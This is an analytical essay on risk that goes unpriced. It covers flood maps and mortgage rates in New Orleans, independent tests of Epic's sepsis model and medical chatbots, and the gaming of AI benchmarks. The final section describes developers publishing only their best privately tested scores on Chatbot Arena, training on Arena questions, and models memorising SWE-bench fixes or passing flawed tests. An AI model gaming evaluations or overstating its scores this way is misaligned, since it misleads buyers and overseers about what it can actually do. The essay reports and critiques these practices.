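Six basis points also looks high for the flood risk on one mortgage. In the example of the couple with the $320,000 loan, a 0.9% yearly chance of flooding added about 1.7 basis points to the lender's expected loss if the house was uninsured. On the same assumptions, the risk would justify 6 basis points only if the yearly chance were about 3% and every owner cancelled the insurance. Banks may have thought the new map understated the risk by that much, or expected much deeper flooding than in the example. They may also have raised rates for a different reason.

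An earlier conference draft, *Do Banks Price Flood Risk in Mortgage Originations* (Arseneau and Kara, 2024), suggested another explanation. A household that no longer has to buy insurance can afford a higher mortgage payment, and a bank with little local competition may take part of that saving by charging a higher rate. The draft found that banks with branches in or near New Orleans raised their rates more than other banks did. This fits both explanations, because a local bank may know more about flooding and may also have more power over prices.

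The 2025 paper favors the explanation based on risk. Its main evidence comes from homes near the new boundary, where those removed from the flood zone and those still in it are at similar elevations and differ mainly in the insurance requirement. The rate increase was statistically significant there, but not farther from the boundary. However, the estimates for the more distant homes are too imprecise to rule out an increase of the same size. A bank that was merely taking a share of the saving would also have charged more near the boundary.

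Banks also securitized 84% of these loans within a year, so they soon passed on most of the default risk. They kept collecting the payments, and borrowers who fall behind cost the collector money, but that is only a modest reason to charge for flood risk. The 2024 draft found no difference between removed and remaining homes in the share of loans securitized, so there is no sign that banks selectively sold loans on the newly exempt homes. However, a small difference would be hard to detect because banks sold most loans anyway.

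Nationally, large banks seem to respond to flood risk by refusing loans, and hardly at all by changing interest rates. The New Orleans records contain only loans that banks made, so they can't show whether refusals rose as well.

### The flood of August 2017

Arseneau and Kara think a flood explains why the higher rates didn't last. In early August 2017, nine inches of rain fell on New Orleans in four hours while several critical pumps were out of service, and the water took more than 14 hours to drain. Insured owners filed claims, which gave lenders their first chance to see who had kept flood insurance.

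The quarter of city blocks with the highest share of removed homes averaged 2.1 claims each and the other blocks 1.6, with average damage of around $55,000 per block in both groups. If the owners of removed homes had cancelled their insurance in large numbers, the first group should have had few claims. Arseneau and Kara suggest that lenders learned from the claims that many owners had kept their insurance and that the removed homes were about as likely to flood as the others. The lenders then went back to treating removed homes like the others.

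A claim requires both a flood and a policy. Owners would file 20 claims if 50 homes flooded and 40% were insured, but also if 100 homes flooded and 20% were insured. Arseneau and Kara infer from similar claims that insurance coverage was similar, then use the similar coverage to argue that flooding was similar, but the claims alone can't establish both. The comparison blocks also include homes that were never in the zone, whose owners may have had little insurance.

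The timing doesn't fit well either. The difference in down payments had already faded by 2017, before the flood. When Arseneau and Kara measured interest rates by half-year, the gap was insignificant in the first half of 2017 and significant again in the second half, most of which came after the flood. Perhaps lenders needed months to learn from the claims. But each half-year has only about 114 loans on remaining homes, so some of this movement is probably noise.

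New Orleans owners may well have kept their insurance after the flood map shrank. The Louisiana Department of Insurance reported that in December 2016 over 40% of homes in and around the city had federal flood insurance, compared with 23.4% statewide. But the new map had taken effect only about two months earlier, and many owners who meant to cancel may have been waiting for their policies to run out.

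Few American cities have a memory of flooding comparable to New Orleans's, and Arseneau and Kara accept that banks elsewhere may be less attentive. Their data also leave out smaller banks and the non-bank companies that now make most mortgages. The study is decent evidence that large banks noticed a big, well-publicized map change in a city famous for floods, but much weaker evidence of how lenders treat places FEMA has never studied, such as the land along a creek in Ohio.

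### Who gets a map changed

New Orleans waited seven years for its final map, which isn't unusual. FEMA studies the flood hazard and draws a preliminary map with the community. It then allows 90 days for appeals and comments, according to FEMA's *Community Members' Guide to Initiating Map Revisions*, and a scientific panel can hear disputes. After FEMA's final decision, the community has six months to adopt the map into local law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025) gives the intended length as three to five years, but the process often takes six and a half or more. FEMA's technical advisers think 25 months would be ideal. Some of the delay is useful, since the New Orleans appeals corrected mistakes that FEMA acknowledged.

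Owners can also ask for changes after the community adopts a map. If the natural ground under a building is higher than the map shows, FEMA can issue a Letter of Map Amendment. If a levee or other construction has reduced the risk, the community can request a Letter of Map Revision. The requester usually pays and must provide scientific evidence, often from an engineer.

FEMA approves about 90% of requests for amendments, according to research by Sarah Pralle of Syracuse University. This doesn't prove that FEMA is careless, because owners have no reason to apply if their engineer's findings don't support an amendment. In *To Appeal and Amend*, a study of recently updated maps, Lea and Pralle (2021) found that changes had removed over 20,000 more buildings from flood zones than they had added. Changes were more common where homes were more expensive, buildings were newer and more of the residents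 were white. Wealthier owners can more easily pay an engineer, but newer houses may also stand on higher foundations, so the pattern isn't proof of favoritism.

Even if FEMA decided every request correctly, the process would push the map's errors in one direction. Suppose a map wrongly puts 100 houses inside the zone and wrongly leaves 100 outside. Owners in the first group can save money by pointing out the mistake, and 90 of them do. Owners in the second group would have to pay an engineer to prove that they need insurance, so none do. The map now has fewer errors than before, but 100 of the remaining 110 are houses with unmapped flood risk. (AI developers have a similar interest in the benchmarks that rank them.)

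The best-known recent case is Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas. Foley, Keller and Mustian (2025) examined the federal records for the Associated Press in *Camp Mystic appealed to remove buildings from FEMA's 100-year flood map*. FEMA's 2011 map put the camp in the flood zone. After an appeal, FEMA removed 15 of the camp's buildings from the zone in 2013, and it removed 15 more at a second site nearby in 2019 and 2020. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *FEMA Approved Camp Mystic Appeals To Exempt Buildings From Flood Zone* summarizes a separate report from FEMA's records, which also gives 15 removals in 2013. On July 4, 2025, a flood killed at least 27 campers and counselors, as well as the camp's owner, Dick Eastland.

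We can't conclude that the appeals caused the deaths. The flood was far bigger than the 1% flood shown on the map, and Chris Steubing, who heads an association of Texas floodplain managers, said that buildings two or three feet higher might still have been swept away. Being in the zone brings an insurance requirement and stricter building rules but not a flood siren, and the county had no warning system. The records don't show why the camp appealed.

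The removals still show that a building can qualify for an exemption by a small margin. Some of the exempted buildings were within two feet of the expected flood level by the camp's own calculations, which Pralle said left almost no margin for error. At the newer site, FEMA's map didn't mark the adjacent creek as a hazard, while First Street's model put most of the site at risk in a 1% flood.

### Premiums for the house, requirements for the zone

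The federal flood insurance program used to base premiums on the flood map and on a building's height relative to the expected flood level (WWNO, 2025). In 2021 FEMA began to replace this method with Risk Rating 2.0, which estimates the risk of each property. The insurance requirement didn't change and still depends on the map. FEMA therefore has two measures of the same house, one used to set the premium and another used to determine whether the owner has to buy insurance. A house just outside the flood zone can have a high premium because FEMA estimates that its risk is high, even though its owner isn't required to insure it.

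About two thirds of premiums rose in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). Congress limits increases to 18% a year for a main home, so an owner who pays $650 for a policy that should cost $2,000 reaches the full price after seven annual increases. It may take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach full price.

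Higher premiums also led fewer people to buy or keep flood insurance. A study of the reform, described in EDF's *Study Finds FEMA's New Flood Insurance Pricing Is Improving Risk Signals* (2025), compared ZIP codes facing large increases with those facing small ones. Claims Journal (2025) reports that new policies fell by 11% to 39%, depending on the size of the increase, and existing policies fell by 5% to 13%. Poorer ZIP codes lost the most coverage.

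Accurate premiums clearly help the insurer and any buyer who asks for a quote before choosing a house. But where the law doesn't require insurance, an owner can respond to an accurate premium by going without. More of the flood risk then falls on the household and, if the household defaults, on Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which charge their usual guarantee fee and nothing extra for that risk.

Louisiana's state and local governments have challenged the new premiums in court. InsuranceNewsNet's *Flood insurance rates are soaring in New Orleans area* reports that they object, among other things, that the prices don't match FEMA's own maps and don't account for new levees. The objection about the maps is strange, because the reform was meant to measure flood risk that the maps leave out. The objection about the levees would be serious if true.

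### The maps and the program in late 2026

GAO's *Flood Insurance*, published in October 2026, estimates that 43% of properties inside mapped flood zones have flood insurance, compared with 2% outside. Using First Street's data, GAO counts about 13 million high-risk properties outside the zones. The number of federal policies has fallen from 5.5 million in 2010 to 4.5 million now, although private insurers have made up for the decline.

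The auditors want Congress to add heavy rainfall to the insurance requirement and to make the risk of each property public. They also suggest requiring lenders to provide a flood insurance quote with every federally backed mortgage. The quote requirement looks like the easiest proposal to defend, because it would force nobody to buy insurance and would show buyers FEMA's risk estimate for the particular house, in dollars, before the sale.

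FEMA told ABC News that it was revising some flood maps and that the process takes at least 18 months (ABC13 Houston, *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners, leaving millions without insurance*, 2026). Some rural places have no map to revise. After floods in Michigan this year, Webber and Wildeman found many homeowners who were uninsured and didn't know they were at risk (*No maps, no insurance*, 2026).

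The National Flood Insurance Program's future is uncertain. Congress has extended it 36 times since 2017, most recently until December 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*). When it lapsed during the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, it could not sell or renew policies. It also owed the Treasury $22.5 billion in early 2025, even though Congress had cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

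In May 2026 a council that President Trump set up to review FEMA proposed moving federal flood policies to private insurers. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could lead to adverse selection, because private companies would insure the safer houses and leave the riskier ones to the federal program, which can't refuse a customer because of risk. The proposal could also reduce funding for flood maps, because a fee on each federal policy helps pay for mapping, and FEMA would no longer collect it from owners who moved to a private insurer. Congress adds only $100 million to $280 million a year for mapping, and the council did not recommend a way to replace the lost fees.

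## Medical AI: test scores compared with results in use

A flood map can go decades before a flood tests it, but a hospital that installs a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can find out within months whether the system flagged the patients who became septic. In such a check, the first version of the most widely used sepsis system did much worse than its developer's figures. In another study, language models could name the right illness but gave members of the public no measurable help. The sepsis system's second version is a big improvement, and clinicians in Kenya wrote better treatment plans when a language model checked their work. It is still unclear whether any of these tools makes patients healthier.

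### A warning system that missed two thirds of cases

Epic Systems sells electronic health records software, which came with a model for predicting sepsis. When researchers tested the model, 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using Epic's software, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Fierce Healthcare reported that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the sepsis model. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert.

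Epic's documents reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test. It covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and the AUC was 0.63. Their hospital sent alerts at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range. The published figures imply these results:

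| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the septic patients. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It did identify 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 alerts.

Epic used the same 183 patients in its defense. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the model would probably have caught people whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic also objected that a cutoff of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients but was too low for ward doctors and nurses. A higher cutoff would reduce false alarms, but the model, which missed two thirds of cases at a cutoff of 6, would then miss even more. It also wouldn't change the AUC, which covers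 every possible cutoff.

Epic had a better answer to the complaint that its model was secret, since hospitals that bought the software could see the full formula and the accuracy figures. There was also some favorable evidence in Healthcare Innovation, which described a sample of 11,500 patients in which the system was associated with 4% lower mortality from sepsis. Mortality is a more important measure than AUC, but a hospital that installs a sepsis alert may improve its sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so the model may not account for all of the difference.

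### Why the score fell

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified septic patients from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. In effect, it had trained the model to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it.

The definition alone can change a score a lot. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in one health system, without showing doctors the scores. They then graded the same scores against three standard definitions:

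| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A developer could truthfully advertise 0.94 to a hospital that would measure 0.85.

The mix of patients also affects the AUC. Under Sepsis-3, the model's AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. About two thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and the model could easily give them low scores. A developer that counts all visits will therefore report a higher AUC than one that counts only admitted patients.

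Some hospitals also have patients whose sepsis is harder to predict. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. The first version of the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

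Finally, an alert is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to order treatment or tests for sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had begun ordering these before the patient met the definition.

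The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors' own suspicions. It also had fewer test results early in a patient's stay, which probably explains part of the drop.

These problems can arise even if the developer is completely honest and does nothing to prepare its model for the test.

### Epic's second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The bad publicity therefore didn't prompt the project, though it may have influenced the result. The new model uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients.

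Singh and other researchers tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 visits at four health systems (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results agreed with the developer's. The new model also predicted sepsis before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from that period.

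False alarms are still common. When the cutoff was set to catch 60% of septic patients, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The cutoff needed to reach 60% ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients.

The 60% figure overstates the share of septic patients the model caught, because it leaves out those who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour without having had a blood count. The researchers excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all septic patients, so the model caught about 42% of the total (60% of the remaining 70%). Doctors may have spotted many of the excluded patients anyway, since they were so ill on arrival.

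The study also counted patients as septic only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed was counted as not having it. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new model saved lives.

### Chatbots and the public

Sepsis alerts go to trained staff, but many people now describe their symptoms directly to a chatbot. They might take a language model's high score on medical exam questions as evidence that this is a good idea. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether it is a good idea in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial led from Oxford and published in February 2026.

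Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the illnesses that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. All participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

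The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did equally well at choosing what to do next, and about 43% of all their answers were right. The models alone chose the right action 56% of the time, which isn't very impressive either.

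The first big drop in the table happened because people left out necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

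The second drop happened because participants didn't recognize the right answer when they got it. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 39% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked suggestions at random.

An exam question can't reveal either failure, because its writer has already picked out the relevant facts and nobody has to act on the answer. Bean and colleagues checked this by giving the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with a second language model. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their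 results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The trial was artificial too, because participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real and frightening headache would probably describe it more carefully. But the control group was also imagining, so this casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the comparison. The control group may have had an advantage, since its members could use their usual methods while the others had to use the chatbot.

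### Newer models and a trial in Kenya

The Oxford researchers collected their data in 2024, and newer models may do better. But Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, found no overall improvement across 22 versions of ChatGPT in judging whether to seek care. The best version got 74% of the answers right. They tested the models alone, on 45 written cases, and did not measure how well people would use the advice.

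OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, and found that its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that a single response doesn't reflect normal use, because the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context. Another group partly repeated the test on five leading models and could not consistently reproduce the failure rate. OpenAI's objection is reasonable, but the Oxford conversations show that a chat with a real person can also make the advice worse. John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA Health, sensibly concluded that such a product needs a controlled trial before its launch.

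A trial in Kenya tested an AI tool with real patients. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics around Nairobi, built the tool, called AI Consult, to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. The clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. One of them told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would normally have missed. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which was also used in the Oxford trial, so a newer model can't explain any difference in results. But the Kenyan users had medical training, and the tool checked their notes automatically, so they didn't have to ask it the right question.

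*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly gave an AI decision support tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Based on expert review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 70% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and about the same increase in the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. An earlier study of 39,849 visits, which OpenAI ran with Penda, had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but the randomized trial also found improvements in both diagnosis and treatment.

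The effect on patients was much less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it.

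The best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The model cost $0.04 per patient, so if the estimate is right, avoiding one failure costs only about $8 in model fees. But about 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool, so a study needs a very large sample to detect an improvement.

Officers also failed to follow some good advice. The researchers reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious warning, and rated 92% of its responses as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of the cases and ignored it in 23%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. Training helps people use a model, but it evidently doesn't solve the whole problem.

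### Who knew, and who paid

There is no good evidence that Epic knew its first model would do badly at Michigan and hid it. The company knew how it had defined sepsis, and its customers could see the accuracy figures, but neither side had results from testing the model on each hospital's own patients. A hospital could have run this test using its own records, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

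Lack of knowledge also poorly explains why organizations kept using the first version after 2021, when the Michigan results were public. Epic reported that more than 100 were still using it in August 2025. Some may barely have been using it, since STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals switched them off. Others may have lacked the staff to train and test a replacement.

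Chatbot developers, unlike the people typing in symptoms, can find out how ordinary people do with their models by running a trial like Oxford's. Bean and colleagues studied what users did, so their results can't show whether any developer knew about the gap between test scores and results in use.

The sepsis model's false alarms took up hospital staff time. At Michigan, spending five minutes on each of the 6,128 flagged stays without sepsis would have taken about 510 hours in less than a year. Patients bore the risk from the 1,709 cases the model missed, but those misses didn't necessarily all cause harm, because doctors can notice sepsis without an alert. The model did harm only if staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance, or ignored a correct alert after too many false ones. The Michigan researchers didn't measure either of these effects, or deaths.

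Nobody in the Oxford trial was really ill. In ordinary life, a person who wrongly stays at home bears the harm, while a health service or insurer may pay for an unnecessary hospital visit.

None of these studies examined prices or contracts, so they can't show whether the risk was unpriced. Epic supplied its model as part of a larger software package. The published accounts give no separate price for the model and mention no refund or discount after the 2021 results. The Kenyan figure of $0.04 is the closest to a price, and it depends on how much text the model processes, so a clinic would pay the same for a warning that saved a baby's life as for one that was wrong. Penda or a hospital could have a contract that makes the developer pay for some mistakes, but the researchers didn't report liability terms.

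## AI leaderboards: what happens when developers prepare for the test

Epic's first sepsis model did far worse at Michigan than in the company's own figures, even though nobody had trained it to score well on a public test. Developers of general-purpose language models prepare for public tests because buyers and journalists compare the scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to score highly on a single benchmark.

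A score can rise in three ways without the model becoming more useful to a buyer. Test questions and answers can get into the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. It can also train the model on the kinds of questions and answers that the test rewards. The evidence for all three is decent, but there is much less agreement about how many points they add. For the best-known leaderboard, estimates of the gain from selective publication range from about 11 points to about 100.

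### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest test score. Luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of the scores land within 10 points of the true level. Any one version has about a 7% chance of scoring at least 15 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.933^10, or about 50%. On average, the published score is about 15 points above the true level.

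| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions but in proportion to the noise. If the standard deviation were 5 points, every figure in the table would halve.

The table also assumes that each version's luck is independent. But related versions of a model tend to get the same questions wrong, so testing another one adds less chance of a lucky high score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions need the same allowance for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. That would reduce the table's 20 points to very roughly 12 to 18.

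Every score in this example is genuine. The published one misleads only because the reader doesn't know about the other nine.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 15-point lead about 52%. A 15-point gain is therefore hard to notice in use, but it can move a model several places up a crowded ranking.

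In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected live contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing under false names. They found 27 from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Academic labs had none. Developers did not have to publish the results of these private tests, so, like homeowners who appeal only the flood map errors that cost them money, they could publish only the results that helped them.

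Singh and colleagues then tried this themselves, submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10, as in the example of the ten equal models. A 17-point gap between identical models could easily arise by chance. Two different late versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap wide enough that one version was probably better.

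*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, the company that ran the site, correctly notes that the two scores for the identical models were within the margin of error. But a developer who publishes only the best of many scores benefits from that margin.

The company had a better case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a boost of about 100 points from testing ten versions but elsewhere only about 50 from testing twenty, when more versions should give a bigger boost. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would imply a standard deviation of only about 5 points. The boost also shrinks after release, because the version was not selected for its luck in the new votes. If the site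 weights all votes equally, another 3,000 would cut an 11-point boost to about 5 or 6.

LMArena added that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. This fix is sensible, but it doesn't tell readers how many versions the developer tried. A developer also gets much of its publicity on launch day, when the boost is largest.

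Neither side is neutral. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena was earning $100 million a year from paid evaluations, so it now has a commercial reason to keep developers happy. On the evidence, LMArena is probably closer to the truth about the size of the boost, but Singh and colleagues are right that a ranking shouldn't depend on how many attempts a company can afford.

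Private testing also gives unusually clear evidence of who knew what. Economists had to infer from lending patterns whether banks knew about flood risk outside the mapped flood zone, but a developer that tests 27 versions and publishes one score certainly knows more about that score than its customers do. The developer may still know nothing about whether the model will fail in a customer's product.

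### Training for the voters

Developers with models on the site also receive many of the questions that visitors ask, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. New questions make the test harder to memorize than a fixed one, but the repeats make the difference smaller than it appears.

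To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena questions, and also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
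|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena objected that the result doesn't show how people would vote, because another language model judged the answers. Rankings on those 500 questions agree closely with the Arena's human rankings, but that agreement might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

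The gain may also be real, since a model that learns from visitors' questions may give those visitors better answers. But the visitors are an unrepresentative sample of the world's users. One released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A hospital that wants a model to sort referral letters can't assume that the model these visitors vote for will help its doctors.

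### SWE-bench Verified, from launch to retirement

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer later fixed in one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own solution. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that are hidden from the model. The first set failed on the old code and should pass if the problem is fixed, while the second set passed on the old code and should still pass if the solution hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

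Some of the original tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. It released the new set in August 2024, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described it as a more reliable measure of whether models could solve real-world software issues. Developers came to routinely report their scores on it when announcing new models.

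Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what its staff found when they investigated the slowdown. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of these tasks, the tests or the description had serious faults. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem report never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

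That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so even a superb model with no inside knowledge would score at most about 84%. There may be more faults among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed".

OpenAI also found contamination. The reports and fixes are all on the public internet, where developers gather training data. OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to test how much of each task three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, down to the line numbers, when given only a task's identification code.

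Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the problem report didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced it. When scores are near 84%, a higher score may mostly show that a model remembers more answers. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many points models gained from memory overall, and a model that recalls a few fixes may still be able to solve the other tasks itself.

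OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's automated review had flagged 200 tasks as broken, and its human reviewers had flagged 249. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks solved, but even on the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those probably had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

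OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones its rivals report. Its audits are still fairly convincing, because it published examples that anyone can check and its own models were among the contaminated models.

### Would a project accept the code?

A fix can pass the tests even if no project would want it. Four people who maintain three of the 12 Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so they were strict or inconsistent.

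Even allowing for that, they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the automated tests. Their approval rate, adjusted in the same way, averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

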